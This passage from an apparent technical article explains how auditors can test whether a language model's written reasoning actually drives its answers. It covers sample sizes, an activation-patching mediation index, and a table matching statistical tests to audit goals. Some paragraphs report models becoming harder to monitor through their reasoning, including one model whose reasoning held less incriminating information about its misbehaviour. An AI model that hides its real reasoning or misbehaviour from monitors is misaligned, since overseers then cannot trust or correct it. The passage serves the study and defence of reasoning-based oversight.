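To find such cases, an auditor has to measure the direct effect on each question. With probabilities near 50%, this takes about 107 sampled answers for each of the two combinations of prompt and reasoning if the margin is 20 points, and about 1,700 if it is 5 points. An auditor who can read the model's token probabilities needs far fewer, because only the reasoning varies between runs.

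The auditor can then report the share of questions with a large direct effect. Suppose the auditor picks 59 questions at random and finds no large direct effect on any of them. If 5% or more of all such questions had one, the chance of this result would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the share is below 5%, provided the measurements on individual questions are accurate. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need 299 questions.

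### An index for each layer and question

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, looked for bypassing inside the model. They ran each question with and without written reasoning, then copied internal states from the run without reasoning into the run with it, at the positions of the reasoning tokens. They measured how far this lowered the log probability of a reference answer. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. Their mediation index for one layer is

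index = (reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

If the reasoning drop is 0.9 and the control drop is 0.3, the index is (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. The researchers set the index to zero when the control drop is larger or when both drops are tiny. Drops of 9 and 3 would also give 0.5, so the index does not measure the share of an effect that passes through the reasoning.

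On StrategyQA, the index averaged over all layers and questions was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4 and zero for Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning makes a model rely more on its text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the index was close to zero for nearly every question. On GSM8K, it tended to be higher for problems that needed several arithmetic steps.

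These averages combine a few high values with a great many zeros. For Qwen3-8B, the average index was 0.0014, and 0.14% of layers were active, meaning that they had an index above zero. With 20 questions and 36 layers there are 720 values, and both figures fit a single value close to 1 and 719 zeros. For phi-4, they fit six values averaging about 0.87 and 794 zeros. On the few questions where the index picked up any reliance on the text, it was therefore very strong at some layers. (The paper gives identical figures for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B in every column, which is probably a copying error.)

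A zero does not prove that the model bypassed its reasoning, either. The researchers acknowledge that a model may move information from the reasoning tokens to other positions at an early layer. Replacing the states at the reasoning tokens in a later layer then has no effect, even though the text influenced the answer. An auditor could use the index to find questions worth testing with a text swap, but a low average is poor evidence that the text doesn't affect a model's answers.

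### Models that need less written reasoning

Direct routes to the answer are likely to become more common as models get better at solving problems without writing anything down. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that this ability, which makes reasoning harder to monitor, improved as models got better at predicting text in pretraining (as perplexity fell) and with some architecture changes. It also reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' ability to control what their reasoning text contains, which makes monitoring harder too. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

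draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also links lower perplexity to greater ability without written reasoning, and calls on all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. According to Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of task that models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. They measure length by the time a person typically takes.

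In December 2026, UK AISI reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the models it tests before release. Taylor and colleagues add that some were weakening faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, says that without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. At one doubling a year, that increase would take about 2.7 years.

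OpenAI's own evaluations, quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

These results give reason to expect the second link to be zero or weak on more questions, although a model that can solve a problem without writing may still use what it writes. Suppose b is 0.8 on questions that a model can't solve without writing and zero on the rest. If a new model can solve 70% of an audit's questions without writing, up from 20%, the average b falls from 0.64 to 0.24. The auditor then needs about seven times as many runs to detect it with the same power, even though b hasn't changed on the harder questions. If the hint also has little effect on the reasoning for the easier questions, more of the audit's questions fall near the double null, where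 the Sobel and joint significance tests have very little power.

The auditor should run each question with reasoning switched off and report results separately for the questions the model can and cannot solve that way. An earlier model's pass is weak evidence about a new model, even on the same questions.

Hard questions don't guarantee a strong second link. A model may need its chain of thought to find the right answer but not to follow a professor's suggestion, because the prompt already names option B and the model can choose it without any calculation. To test whether complicated influences have to pass through the text, an auditor needs a hint that takes work to use, like METR's harder clues.

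Training can also strengthen the second link. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues reward a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its output. This made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe responses. It also restored some monitorability to models that had lost it through other training, such as training to shorten their reasoning. But the reward doesn't directly require the model to disclose a hint. If the model makes a bad argument for B and then answers B, its reasoning is informative about the output even if it never mentions the professor.

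### Matching the test to the audit

The right test depends on what the auditor wants to show and whether the auditor can insert text into the model's reasoning.

| What the auditor wants to show | What the auditor can do | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning carries some of the hint's effect | Rerun the model and score its reasoning | Joint significance test with a separate intercept for each question and prompt, standard errors clustered by question, and a Monte Carlo interval for the size of the effect |
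| The same, with few questions | Rerun the model and score its reasoning | Tofighi's bootstrap, or the permutation test that also requires both links to be significant |
| The reasoning carries some of the hint's effect | Swap reasoning texts | Paired t-test, with a swap between two texts from the same prompt as a control; a sign test if most differences are zero |
| Little of the hint's effect bypasses the reasoning | Swap reasoning texts on a few hundred questions or more | Paired test of the indirect effect combined with an equivalence test of the direct effect |
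| Few questions have a large direct effect | Swap many texts on each question | Equivalence test on each question, then an upper limit on the share with a large direct effect |
| Particular questions, out of several hundred, show mediation | Run each question many times under both prompts | HDMT, checked against a Bonferroni correction |
| Particular sentences affect the answer | Continue the model's reasoning from any point | Resampling, with an interval for each sentence's effect |
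| The reasoning acknowledges the hint | Read the full reasoning | Hint-verbalization test, with a hand check of the classifier |
| A monitor can tell what the model did | Run a monitor on cases with known behaviour | Detection and false alarm rates, adjusted for how rare the behaviour is in use |
| The reasoning carries some of the hint's effect | Read only a summary of the reasoning | No valid mediation test without the developer's cooperation |
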